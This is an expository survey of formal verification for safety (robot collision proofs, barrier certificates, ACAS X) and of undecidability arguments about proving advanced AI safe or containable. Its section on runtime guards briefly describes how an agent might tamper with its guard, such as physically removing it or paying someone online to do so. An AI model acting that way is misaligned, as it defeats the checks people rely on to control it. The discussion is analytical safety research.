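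A single program represented the robot and its surroundings, with some instructions that allowed more than one outcome, such as "set the obstacle's velocity to any value up to V". KeYmaera, a theorem prover for machines that combine software with physical motion, then checked that no run of this program ends with a moving robot in contact with an obstacle. KeYmaera carried out 85 per cent of the proof steps automatically, but people had to supply the invariants.

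The proof leaves v, b, A, e and V as symbols, so the theorem holds for both a slow vacuum cleaner and a fast warehouse truck. The researchers also proved versions for faulty equipment. If the robot may misjudge its position by up to 20 cm, it must keep an extra 20 cm of distance. If slippery ground may halve its braking power, the 2.4575 m required in the example grows to 4.61 m. Further theorems cover any number of obstacles, and obstacles that change direction between the robot's decisions.

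Each guarantee restricts how the robot can move. For example, a robot might accelerate and brake at 1 m/s², make a decision every 0.05 s and be 1.25 m from the nearest obstacle. It may then travel at up to 1.48 m/s if the obstacle is fixed, but only 0.77 m/s if the obstacle can move at 1 m/s. When the obstacle is 0.25 m away, as in a doorway, the limits are 0.61 m/s for a fixed obstacle and 0.12 m/s for a moving one.

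Some of that excess caution comes from simplifying the proof. A robot on a curved path is never further from its starting point than the distance it has driven, so the basic rule treats every curve as a possible straight line towards the obstacle. A robot driving 4 m round a circle 2 m in circumference must then allow for 4 m of travel, although it never gets more than about 0.64 m from where it began. Mitsch and colleagues proved a less restrictive rule that also uses the obstacle's distance from the circle.

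### Barrier certificates for continuous motion

Between two decisions the robot keeps moving, and the proof has to cover every instant in between. On a straight line this is easy, because school physics gives the distance covered at each moment. For many other systems no such formula exists. Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, showed how to manage without one. They look for a function B that gives every state of the system a number, such that:

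- B is positive in every unsafe state;
- B is zero or negative in every state where the system can start;
- B never increases as the system moves, whatever state it is in and whatever disturbances act on it.

Such a function is called a barrier certificate. B starts at or below zero and cannot rise, so it never becomes positive. Because B is positive in every unsafe state, the system never reaches one. "B is at most zero" is therefore an invariant for continuous motion.

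Take a weight bouncing on a spring, with displacement x and velocity v, in units that make its mass and the spring's stiffness equal to 1. Friction changes its velocity at the rate −dv, where d is never negative but is otherwise unknown and may vary from moment to moment. The weight's acceleration is then −x − dv. Suppose that it starts with x² + v² at most 1, and that the spring snaps if x reaches 2 in either direction. Let B = x² + v² − 1. B is at most zero at the start and at least 3 when the spring snaps. Its rate of change is

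2xv + 2v(−x − dv) = −2dv²,

which is never positive, so the spring never snaps. Nobody computed the weight's path, and nobody could have done so without knowing the friction.

The robot's invariant is also a barrier certificate, at least while the robot brakes. The function is B = v²/2b + Vv/b − D, with people's movements treated as the disturbance. Braking shrinks the first two terms at least as fast as the gap D can close, so B cannot rise. For machines that switch between modes such as braking and accelerating, Prajna and Jadbabaie use a separate function for each mode and require that no switch takes the system from a value of zero or less to a positive one.

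They also give a more permissive version of the theorem, which requires the rate of change of B to be zero or negative only at points where B = 0. As printed, this condition is too weak. Suppose x grows steadily at a rate of 1, and let B = x³. The rate of change of B is then 3x², which is zero at x = 0, the only point where the condition applies. Yet x moves from −1, where B is negative, to 1, where B is positive. Requiring that B not increase anywhere, as in the list above, avoids the problem.

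Because the method never computes a path, it can work even for chaotic systems. Finding B is difficult. If polynomials describe the system, a computer can search for a polynomial B by trying to write the expressions that must not be negative as sums of squares, which are never negative. For polynomials of a fixed degree, the amount of computation grows fairly slowly with the number of variables. A failed search doesn't show that the system is unsafe, since a more complicated B may exist. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* extends the method to random disturbances, where it gives an upper limit on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state.

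### Checking a system that nobody designed for proof: ACAS X

The robot's designers could build the safety rule into its controller. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took a different approach with ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them how to avoid it. The FAA was developing it to replace TCAS, the system then required on large passenger aircraft. ACAS X gives only vertical instructions, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". It is meant to keep two aircraft from coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

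ACAS X's designers built a model of how likely aircraft are to climb, descend or turn, and had a computer score each instruction in each situation, rather than writing rules for choosing one. The scores weigh the risk of a near-collision against the nuisance of needless alerts. The resulting table covers 648,591,384,375 combinations of positions, speeds and previous instructions, and in flight ACAS X interpolates between its entries. The table does not record why one instruction is better than another, so it contains no argument that a proof could follow.

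In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked with the development team and split the problem in two. They first ignored the table and asked when a given instruction is safe. Suppose a pilot who is descending is instructed to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. To comply, the pilot must at least accelerate upwards at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity until the aircraft reaches that rate, and then hold it. The pilot may climb harder in infinitely many ways, but the aircraft will always stay on or above this minimal path. Another aircraft that stays clear below or to the side of the minimal path is therefore clear of every possible flight that complies. This gives a formula for the safe region of each instruction, which serves the same purpose as the robot's stopping distance.

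They then proved in KeYmaera that no near-collision ever happens if every instruction passes the test for its safe region. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which reuses the proof, puts the theorem in one line:

(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] nocol

Here L means that the aircraft are in the safe region. In each cycle, the system either issues a new instruction that passes the test L or leaves the old one in force, the pilot chooses an acceleration that complies, and the aircraft move. If the aircraft start in the safe region, they never collide, however many times this cycle repeats. The theorem assumes that the other aircraft flies straight at a constant speed, that the pilot's own aircraft doesn't turn, that the pilot reacts within a set time, and that the system knows both positions and velocities exactly.

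Finally, they compared the table with the formula at every one of its 648.6 billion points. They counted a point as a counterexample if the table's instruction failed the test but another would have passed. Assuming pilots take three seconds to react, they found 15,160,434,734 counterexamples, or 2.3 per cent. The other 97.7 per cent included some unsafe points where no instruction passes the test, for instance when two aircraft are flying head-on and are already too close.

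In one counterexample, the pilot's aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. Another aircraft is 1,200 feet higher and 4,000 feet away, descending at the same rate, and the two are closing horizontally at 180 feet per second. If neither changed course, they would reach the same height after 12 seconds, while still more than 1,800 feet apart horizontally. ACAS X instead instructs the pilot not to climb. The aircraft levels off while the other keeps descending, and about 20 seconds later they are 67 feet apart vertically, with almost no horizontal distance between them. The researchers traced the fault mainly to poor estimates of horizontal timing in the table, and the developers began improving them.

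Many of the counterexamples were less serious, because the proof assumed that the pilot would follow an instruction forever, whereas ACAS X can correct itself a few seconds later. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) therefore proved a second theorem, under which an instruction is acceptable if a later one can still keep the aircraft apart. Checking the table again took about eight days on a cluster of ten 48-core computers. The number of counterexamples fell from around 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly the pilot reacts and how sharply the aircraft manoeuvres. These figures are not collision probabilities, because the designers placed the table's points closer together where the danger is greater, and real encounters are not spread evenly over them.

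The work did not prove ACAS X safe. The theorem applies to any system whose instructions all pass the test, and ACAS X failed at millions of points even under the more forgiving version. Jeannin and colleagues call their comparison a thorough test, not a verification, because it leaves out the values between the points, where interpolation can select an instruction that is not the best choice at any of the surrounding points. The comparison is still far more informative than ordinary testing, because checking one formula at each point determines whether infinitely many possible flights from that point are safe.

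The assumption that the other aircraft flies straight is the easiest to fault, since its pilot may also be trying to avoid a collision. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) drops this assumption. It treats the encounter as a game in which the other pilot may manoeuvre within known limits, even in the worst possible way, and gives conditions under which the first pilot always has a response that avoids a near-collision. The proof covers many more encounters, but it guarantees only that a safe response exists, and the pilot still has to make it. It also needs a limit on the other aircraft's acceleration, because escape from a strictly more manoeuvrable aircraft cannot be guaranteed.

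### Two meanings of "unanticipated"

Proofs of this kind cover situations that nobody listed in advance, but only if those situations meet the proof's assumptions. The people writing the robot's rule may never have thought of a man walking backwards while filming his daughter, or of a loose hospital trolley. The theorem still covers both if neither exceeds 1 m/s and the other assumptions hold.

A child running at 3 m/s is unanticipated in a different sense, because the child breaks one of the theorem's assumptions. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't guarantee safety in this case. Suppose the child is 2.5 m away and running straight at the robot from the example. The robot has more than the required 2.4575 m, so it is allowed to accelerate. It then brakes as hard as it can, but is still moving at about 1.2 m/s when they collide.

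Engineers can watch for broken assumptions while the robot runs. Mitsch and colleagues describe a monitor, derived from the proof, that compares each set of measurements with what the model allows and stops the robot if they do not fit. The monitor helps most when the robot has time to react. If it detected the running child at 2.5 m and the robot braked at once, the robot would still be moving at about 0.9 m/s on contact.

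The other remedy is to weaken the assumption before writing the proof. With V = 3 m/s, the robot would need 4.7575 m of clear space before accelerating, and the theorem would cover the running child. But to cover a car moving at 30 m/s, the robot would need almost 36 m, and about 4.5 m even to start from rest, so it would stay parked in most buildings. If someone instead uses measurements to set V at a speed that most but not all people stay below, the guarantee holds only with some probability.

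Bostrom and Yudkowsky wanted assurance about an AI in contexts that no human has encountered. Such a context may be a new combination of events the proof permits, or it may include events outside the proof's assumptions. An invariant holds for every combination of permitted events, however strange, but it cannot show that the world will stay within the permitted limits. A machine that learns those limits from experience cannot show this either, since it may learn them wrongly. In 2002, two airliners collided over Überlingen, Germany, after TCAS and an air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions. A theorem that assumes pilots follow TCAS does not apply when a pilot follows the controller instead.

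## What undecidability rules out, and how to prove safety anyway

Each proof so far dealt with one system, or one family of similar systems, and somebody had to find an invariant for it. A program that could take the code of any AI system and report whether it is safe would save that work, but nobody can write one. The question is undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm answers it correctly for every system. Undecidability restricts how anyone can go about proving an advanced AI safe, but it does not imply that such a proof is impossible, although several researchers have concluded that it is.

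### Why no program can check every AI system

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it in every case. Suppose a program H could. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program p and uses H to check whether p stops when given its own text. D loops forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When D runs on its own text, it loops if H outputs that it will stop, and stops if H outputs that it will loop. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

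Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) turned this into a result about AI in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*. For any program M and its input, we can build an agent that runs M privately and does something harmful if M ever stops. For example, the agent might control a hospital fire door and shut it on whoever is in the doorway. Running M is only calculation and hurts nobody, so the agent does harm only if M stops. If a universal safety checker existed, we could use it on this agent to find out whether M stops. This would work for every M and so solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Therefore no universal safety checker exists.

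A universal checker would have to settle every mathematical question that amounts to whether a search ever stops. For example, suppose M searches through all positive whole numbers for a case where aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ with n greater than 2, and stops when it finds one. Fermat claimed in the 1630s that there are none, and Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. The agent built from this M is therefore safe, but it took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove it.

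Among agents of this type, only the safe ones are hard to identify. Anyone can discover that an agent is unsafe by running M until it halts, but if the agent is safe, M never halts, and an observer can't establish that by watching it run.

Forcing the agent to act promptly does not help. Suppose the fire door's computer reads its sensors once a second, always responds in time, and runs one more step of M each second. Until M stops, the computer never shuts the door right after a reading that includes a person. Once M has stopped, it shuts the door whenever it detects someone. The computer can break the rule only if M eventually stops, so no general method can check computers of this kind either.

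### Rice's theorem, and a version for agents

Henry Gordon Rice generalised Turing's result in 1953. A program computes a function from inputs to outputs, which is undefined for any input on which the program runs forever. By Rice's theorem, if some programs' functions have a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its function has that property.

The proof uses the same trick. Programs that never stop compute the function that is undefined everywhere. Suppose that this function lacks P. (If it has P, use the opposite property instead.) Pick a computable function g that has P. For any M, write a program that runs M and, if M stops, computes g of its own input. If M stops, this program computes g and so has P. If M runs forever, so does the program, and it lacks P. Anyone who could decide P could therefore solve the halting problem.

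Rice's theorem applies only to properties of what a program computes. Whether a program is shorter than a hundred lines is easy to decide, because that depends only on the program's text.

Jilk applied Rice's theorem to agents by treating an agent's policy as a function from histories to actions. For any viable standard of conduct that some histories violate, one policy meets the standard by always picking a good action, and another fails it by behaving well until a bad action is available and then taking it. Because some policies meet the standard and others don't, Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide for every agent whether it meets the standard.

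The proof also assumes that some program can follow the standard. Suppose a rule requires the door to be open in second n exactly if the nth program in some list of all programs eventually stops. There is always a right action, but no program can always work out which it is. Every program therefore breaks the rule, and a checker that always answers "this agent breaks the rule" would be correct. Nobody would adopt such a rule, so the extra assumption doesn't weaken the theorem in practice. Jilk calls the theorem unsurprising and says its purpose is to make the scope of the limitation explicit.

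### One method for all systems, or one proof for one system

These theorems show that every checking method fails on some system, but not that some single system makes every method fail. Any single agent is either safe or unsafe, and a proof may establish which. For example, the heater's controller is a program, so Rice's theorem covers it, but its safety proof had only two short cases.

*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) makes the same point about Rice's theorem. The biggest advantage people have in proving a particular agent safe is that they choose the agent. A designer can discard a program that is hard to analyse and write an easier one, whereas someone checking a stranger's program has to analyse it as written.

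Even without that choice, people can sometimes settle individual cases that no general method covers. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, very small abstract computers that start with an empty memory and write as many symbols as possible before stopping. The record-holder with five internal states writes 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps. In 2016 nobody knew whether that record was final, because about 40 other five-state machines seemed to run forever but no one had proved that they did. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the question with a computer-checked proof that covers every five-state machine. Its members found arguments that worked for these particular machines, although a general solution to the halting problem is still impossible.

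Yudkowsky argued that calling Friendly AI theoretically impossible is a claim about every possible mind design, which a single counterexample would refute. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, quotes him but puts the burden of proof on the other side. He says that nobody has shown that controlling a highly capable AI is possible even in principle, and that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before investing in it. He grants that a noughts-and-crosses program is fully verifiable, but chooses to study only the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He is right that nobody has produced such a counterexample, but undecidability is not evidence that none exists, because it holds equally for the class of programs that contains the heater.

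### What Gödel's theorem adds

Undecidability rules out an algorithm that can always determine whether a system is safe. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 also implies that, given any fixed set of axioms, some safe systems cannot be proved safe, even with luck or genius.

If a formal system has proofs that a computer can check, and never proves anything false about programs, then some safe agents cannot be proved safe in it. This follows from the halting problem. Suppose that such a system, F, could prove the safety of every safe agent. For any program M, we can build an agent that does harm if and only if M stops. We then run M on one computer while another searches through all the proofs in F for a proof that the agent is safe. If M stops, we see it stop on the first computer. If M never stops, the agent is safe, and the second computer eventually finds the proof. Together the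 two computers would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Gödel's work also yields a specific example, an agent that searches F's proofs for a contradiction, such as a proof that 0 = 1, and does harm if it finds one. If F is consistent, the agent is safe. But a proof in F that the agent is safe would also prove F consistent, and Gödel showed that a consistent system with enough arithmetic has no proof of its own consistency. Anyone who trusts F can add its consistency as a new axiom and prove the agent safe in a few lines. But a similar agent that searches the enlarged system's proofs cannot be proved safe in that system.

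Gödel's theorem therefore implies that, for any given set of axioms, some safe agents cannot be proved safe from those axioms, but it gives no reason to think that a useful, carefully designed AI is one of them. The agents in these arguments are hard to analyse because someone made their behaviour depend on a hard mathematical question, which a designer who wants a proof will avoid doing. The theorem does pose a problem for self-modification, when a system must prove its successors safe using its own axioms.

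### Arguments that draw stronger conclusions

The earliest of these arguments is Shane Legg's 2006 sketch, which did not hold up. According to a second-hand outline in a reader's comment on Artir's blog, Nintil, proving that an AI is both powerful and safe requires proving that it is powerful, which Gödel's theorem prevents. In this outline, the obstacle is proving power, not safety. The engineers who proved that a robot stops in time did not have to prove that its planner was good.

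Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) argue from the undecidability of harm that nobody can contain a superintelligence. They assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program, and that at least one of the operations available to it harms people.

The ability to run any program does not have this consequence. Suppose the hospital lets staff run any program on the fire door's computer, but a separate circuit controls the motor and blocks every "shut" signal while the sensor reports a person. The computer can run any M and can send the signal to shut the door. Nobody can predict in general what the staff's programs will do, but it is easy to prove that the motor never shuts the door straight after a reading that includes a person.

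They also state that a method for detecting harm must simulate the program in isolation and predict the consequences. Their theorem does not depend on this claim, which is false for proofs by invariant because those never follow a particular run. Finally, they dismiss formal verification on the grounds that it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling, whereas a superintelligence would have powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. They may be right, but that is a judgement about engineering, not a consequence of Turing's theorem.

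*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) combines Rice's and Gödel's theorems into a more careful claim, that no algorithm for certifying the safety of AI systems can be sound (it never approves an unsafe system), complete (it approves every safe one) and tractable (it finishes in a reasonable time). This limit is correct, and it leaves room for a method that is sound and tractable but fails to approve some safe systems. But the paper also claims that any system general enough to count as an AGI is impossible to certify because of that generality, which repeats the mistake of concluding that a system can't be certified because it can run any program.

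Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, use Gödel's idea to compare machines with people. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know", and trusted if people assume it is safe. By their definition, an AGI has at least some chance of solving every problem a human can provably solve. They prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at the same time.

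Let A be a system that judges whether programs always stop. A programmer writes a program Q that runs A on Q's own code. If A answers that Q always stops, Q loops forever, and otherwise Q stops immediately. If A is safe, it cannot answer that Q always stops, because that answer would make Q loop and so would be false. A must therefore answer something else, and Q stops. Anyone who assumes A is safe can prove this, but A can never give that answer. This simplified argument assumes that A always finishes and never acts at random. Panigrahy and Sharan remove both assumptions and prove similar results for planning, for finding routes through networks, and for systems that give calibrated probabilities instead of definite answers.

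The theorem holds, but its definition of AGI is so demanding that people don't meet it either. If Q consults a careful logician called Smith instead of A, Smith cannot correctly answer that Q will stop, although a colleague who trusts Smith can prove it. The theorem also doesn't show that the system fails at anything besides contrived problems like this one. "Safe" in the paper also means truthful, so the result applies directly to AI systems that verify other programs, and only indirectly to whether an AI harms anyone.

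### Does Rice's theorem apply to "moral" machines?

Fox objects to the pessimists on different grounds. Rice's theorem covers only properties of the function that a program computes, and many things people want from a machine also depend on how it computes. He imagines a driverless bus carrying twenty schoolchildren, with less than a second to choose between a cliff, a cyclist and an oncoming car. A program that always reaches the right decision but takes an hour would compute the same function as a fast one, yet nobody would call it a moral machine. Similarly, a program might write a secret into its working memory, erase it, and then output something that reveals nothing about it. Anyone who could read the memory before it was erased would learn the secret.

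He therefore argues that Rice's theorem does not settle whether there is a general test for moral machines, or for machines that keep secrets. He agrees that no general test for harm exists if harm depends only on a program's output, as it does in Alfonseca and colleagues' definition. He also proves that a property can still be undecidable when it includes conditions on how the program works. For example, no algorithm can take any program and any number n and decide whether the program has n internal states and stops on every input.

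Fox is right about Rice's theorem, but the halting problem settles most of what he leaves open. For any program M, we can build a machine that runs M for n steps when given an input n symbols long, then outputs a wicked action if M has stopped and a decent one otherwise. This machine is always quick, and all its actions are decent if and only if M never stops. A general test for moral machines would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such test exists, even if the definition requires moral machines to decide quickly.

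His distinction is more useful to someone designing a system than to someone looking for a universal test. The rule "this door never shuts on a person" is undecidable for programs in general. But a simple program can check whether another program's text meets the condition "every instruction to shut the door comes directly after a test that the last reading contained no person." If the text meets this condition and the test works, the door obeys the rule. Some unusual programs obey the rule without meeting the condition, and the designer does not use them.

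### Building only from proved parts

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the undecidability results but argue that developers should build systems whose safety follows from their construction, instead of trying to check arbitrary systems after building them. They start with a finite set of components that provably have the desired property and a finite set of ways to combine them that provably preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems.

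The main example is a neural network, which passes numbers through a series of layers. Each layer does a fixed number of additions, multiplications and simple non-linear operations, so it finishes. A network with finitely many layers therefore finishes too, and proving this doesn't require solving the halting problem.

The method works for finishing because parts that each finish will still finish when combined. Many safety properties don't carry over in this way. For example, the heater from the earlier proof provably keeps a room at or below 25 °C, but two copies in the same room may not. At 23.9 °C both switch on, each adds up to 1 °C, and the next reading may be 25.9 °C. Each heater's proof is still valid, but it assumes that nothing else warms the room. If both heaters switch off at 23 °C instead of 24 °C, we can prove that the pair is safe, but whoever writes that proof has to know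 about the second heater.

To build from proved parts, someone must find components and combining rules that preserve the property people care about. Melo and colleagues give rules that preserve finishing, but none that preserve "does not harm people". They acknowledge that finishing does not make a system aligned, and present it as a starting point that makes further checking possible.

### Limiting how long the system runs

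If a program must stop within a million steps, anyone can find out what it does by running it until it stops. The halting problem arises only because programs in general have no such limit.

Melo and colleagues propose building such a limit into AI systems. A language model produces text one piece at a time and may never produce the piece that marks the end, so developers already cut it off after a fixed length. That limit does not guarantee that an agent will stop, because an agent keeps calling the model in a loop and acting on the results. Each call finishes, but the agent may not, just as the fire door's computer answered every second while M ran on in the background. They therefore propose a counter for the whole agent, which forces it into a final state that it can never leave. They want only about 32 such states, so that human specialists can examine each one. They also suggest that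 an agent that runs past its limit should receive a penalty larger than any reward it could earn, though this works only if the agent actually pursues the reward.

They claim that once stopping is guaranteed, alignment becomes decidable. This is true only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The quick machine that runs M for n steps always stops, but no general method can check it on inputs of every length. Limiting the whole agent's running time solves this problem, because an agent that stops after a fixed number of cycles can receive only finitely many sequences of readings.

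A time limit has other drawbacks. Some machines cannot safely stop, such as an aircraft's controller in flight, so their final state has to be something like "circle until a human takes over". The proof covers only what happens before the deadline, so it would still hold even if the agent opened a slow leak on its last day that did harm afterward. If people restart the agent every morning, they recreate the loop that the counter was supposed to end. Gumbau Mezquita objects that a related method, in which an agent plans only a fixed number of steps ahead, makes the agent unable to account for long-term consequences.

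### Trakhtenbrot's theorem and the finite machine

The halting problem is decidable in principle for a real computer running without outside input, because its memory is finite. A computer with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states. If it runs for more than 2ᵐ steps, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever.

Gumbau Mezquita replies with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 about first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements such as "for every x there is a y that comes after it". A finite structure is a finite collection of objects and the relations between them. Trakhtenbrot showed that no algorithm can list all the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure, provided the language has at least one relation between two objects, such as "comes after".

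To prove this, we can write, for any program M, a sentence that describes a complete run of M. The objects are moments of time and cells of memory. The sentence states what the memory contains at the start, how each moment follows from the one before, and that M stops at some moment. Some finite structure satisfies this sentence exactly when M stops, so its negation is true in every finite structure exactly when M never stops. If an algorithm could list all the sentences true in every finite structure, it would eventually confirm that M runs forever, if it does. Running M would eventually confirm that it stops, if it does, so the two together would solve the halting problem.

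Gumbau Mezquita concludes that restricting AI to finite machines that always stop does not remove undecidability. Checking a property is decidable for one finite machine but undecidable across all possible finite machines.

This reply does not rule out proving that a single fixed system is safe, because an exhaustive search settles the question for any specific finite structure, as the paper acknowledges. Nor does it rule out a proof that covers infinitely many structures. Programmers routinely prove by induction that a sorting program works on lists of every length. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a method that decides every sentence, but such a proof needs to settle only one. The reply matters more for an AI that can extend its own hardware or rewrite its code, because then nobody knows in advance which finite machine to check. Gumbau Mezquita's separate theorem about that case depends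 on how freely the system may change itself.

### Decidable but too expensive

A search that is guaranteed to finish may still take far too long. With four possible readings each second, the fire door can receive 4⁶⁰ sequences of readings in one minute, or about 10³⁶. Gumbau Mezquita puts the number of chess positions at around 10⁴⁴. A computer with only a megabit of memory has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ states, a number with more than 300,000 digits.

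Cleverer methods than listing every case often exist, but theorists have shown that some verification problems are hard for any method. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, collects several of these results:

- Checking simple properties of neural networks built from a common type of unit, the ReLU, is NP-complete. Every known method takes exponentially long on the worst cases.
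- Checking whether a finite system satisfies a formula about its behaviour over time, such as "the door never shuts on a person", is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe to be harder still.
- Checking simple properties of a simplified transformer, the kind of network behind language models, is EXPSPACE-complete. In the worst cases any method needs an amount of memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

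As Großmann points out, all of these describe worst cases, so they do not show that every restricted system is hard to check. The computation needed to check a formula about behaviour over time grows steeply with the formula's length, but only in proportion to the number of states in the system. Engineers therefore routinely check short formulas on quite large systems. The robot proofs avoided this computation altogether, because an invariant covers all the states in one argument.

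Hardness results still matter for AI because nobody designs a large neural network to have a convenient invariant. Designers can avoid worst cases when they choose a system's structure, but they have much less control when training produces it.

### Accepting a verifier that rejects some safe systems

A sound verifier may reject safe systems, so it doesn't have to get every case right. Turing's theorem and the hardness results therefore don't rule out a verifier that is both sound and fast.

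The check on the fire door's text was a sound verifier. Suppose a programmer writes a door program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's claim and shuts the door without looking if it finds one. No counterexample exists, so the program is safe, but the verifier rejects it because one "shut" instruction has no test in front of it. The programmer can add the test and resubmit. Java programmers routinely use this sort of verifier. The Java compiler rejects any program that might read a variable before giving it a value, even if the programmer knows that this can never happen. The programmer then adds a line so that the program compiles.

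By Gödel's theorem, any sound verifier will reject some safe systems, however much anyone improves it. The theorem does not establish how many of those systems are worth building. A verifier that rejects everything is sound but useless, while one that rejects only programs that search for counterexamples to theorems would exclude almost nothing useful. How many useful systems a verifier for advanced AI would reject depends on whether developers can build capable systems in a form it accepts.

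One way to apply the idea is to require the AI to attach a proof of safety to each action it proposes. A simple checker confirms the proof before the action goes ahead. The checker can be small and fast because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Gumbau Mezquita notes a drawback, which is that the system can't take a safe action if the proof is longer than the checker allows. In an emergency, it also can't take a safe action if it hasn't finished finding the proof.

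Proofs about the whole system have a different drawback. Jilk points out that developers would have to repeat the proof each time they change the code, and that for a system that learns, the proof must cover everything it might learn from any sequence of inputs. Yudkowsky had cited microprocessors as complicated designs that engineers do verify. Jilk replies that a microprocessor's specification hardly changes during design, because people have built microprocessors before, whereas the design of a general intelligence will change constantly. He was writing in 2016, when people still did most of the work in long proofs about software, so his estimate of the labour may prove too high. Better tools for finding proofs would not solve the other problem he raises, keeping the specification correct as the design changes.

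### Checking each action as it comes

Jilk thinks a runtime guard would be much less work. The guard receives the history so far and the agent's proposed next action. If the action conforms to the rule, the guard passes it to the motors. If not, the guard substitutes one that does, which in the worst case it can find by trying each possible action in turn. Engineers need to prove only once that the guard works and that every output passes through it, because the proof stays valid however the agent learns or changes.

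Melo and colleagues describe the same arrangement for a neural network. A program checks each output and replaces any that fails with a harmless default. They require the network to finish its calculation, because otherwise there would be no output to check. An external timer can meet that requirement by having the guard issue the default action if the agent has proposed nothing when the time runs out.

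Undecidability is less of an obstacle than it first appears, because a guard can block an action without predicting whether the agent will attempt it. In the earlier example, the agent runs M and shuts the door on somebody if M stops. A universal checker would have to know beforehand whether M stops, but the guard can let M run indefinitely and block the "shut" signal if it ever comes. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment so strictly that no guard of this kind qualifies. Their control method has to let a program run whenever it would do no harm and stop it whenever it would, so it must predict the whole run. Großmann cites their theorem as showing that, for sufficiently expressive systems, it is undecidable at run time whether an action will cause harm. But a guard only has to decide whether the next action breaks a rule, and its designers can choose a rule that makes this easy.

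A guard cannot enforce an undecidable rule, and Jilk warns that a decidable rule may have to forbid whole classes of good behaviour. He suggests rules that refer only to recent events and describe them with simple patterns, since a program can always check these. No guard can enforce the natural rule "build a new agent only if that agent will also obey this rule", because doing so would require the universal checker that cannot exist. A guard can instead require every new agent to have a copy of the same guard, but this rules out successors with different sensors or motors, for which the rule would have no meaning.

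A guard can enforce only safety properties in the formal sense. If the rule is that the computer must eventually sound an alarm after detecting smoke, the guard never has grounds to step in. If the rule sets a thirty-second deadline, the guard can sound the alarm itself when the time is nearly up.

The agent may also be able to tamper with the guard. A computer that controls only a door motor can't do much to the circuit between it and the motor, but a robot with arms could unscrew the guard, and an agent with internet access could pay someone to do it. Jilk therefore wants the rule to forbid tampering, but adds that it may be impossible to compute which actions count as tampering. Any new sensor or motor also requires a new version of the rule, because the guard works with signals whose meaning depends on what they are connected to.

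## Environments that are unknown or cannot be computed

A runtime guard can enforce a rule about signals without predicting what happens next. But most of what people want from an AI system concerns the results of its actions, and a guard that evaluates actions by their results needs a model of the environment to predict them. Critics object that nobody can supply such a model, because the real environment is unknown and may even be uncomputable. This objection combines several difficulties that need different answers.

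An environment may follow no computable rule. For example, a warning lamp might light in second n exactly if the nth program in a list of all programs eventually stops. No program can predict this lamp correctly forever. A coin toss is much easier to handle, because a program can compute the odds. Nobody knows whether nature contains anything like the lamp, but a safety proof often doesn't depend on the answer. The proof that a robot stops before touching anyone assumed only a limit on walking speed, so it covers even people whose paths no program could generate.

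The environment may also follow a computable rule even though the ideal method of discovering that rule is uncomputable. Or a program could simulate the environment in principle, but no real computer could finish running it in time. The amount of computation required is a more serious problem than uncomputability, which gets most of the attention.

### The ideal predictor and its limits

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff described an ideal method of prediction, now called Solomonoff induction. It considers every program that could be generating the observations and gives a program n bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count for more. It then drops the programs that the observations contradict and predicts by a weighted vote of the rest. If some program is generating the observations, the method soon learns to predict them. No computer can run it, because a program that has not yet produced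 its next symbol may be about to do so or may run forever, and finding out which would require solving the halting problem. AIXI, an ideal agent devised by Marcus Hutter, weights possible environments in a similar way and takes the actions with the highest expected total reward, and it is uncomputable for the same reason.

Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* investigates whether a computable predictor could come close. A predictor reads a sequence of 0s and 1s, guessing each digit before seeing it, and learns the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Every computable predictor p guesses every digit wrong on some sequence, which can be built by running p and always writing the opposite of its guess. The program that does this is only slightly longer than p.

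It follows that powerful predictors must be complex. Suppose p learns every sequence that a program of up to n bits can generate. The sequence that defeats p is not one of these, so its shortest program has more than n bits. But a short description of p would yield a short program for that sequence, so no description of p can be much shorter than n bits. Legg also shows that predictors this powerful exist, with descriptions only slightly longer than n bits.

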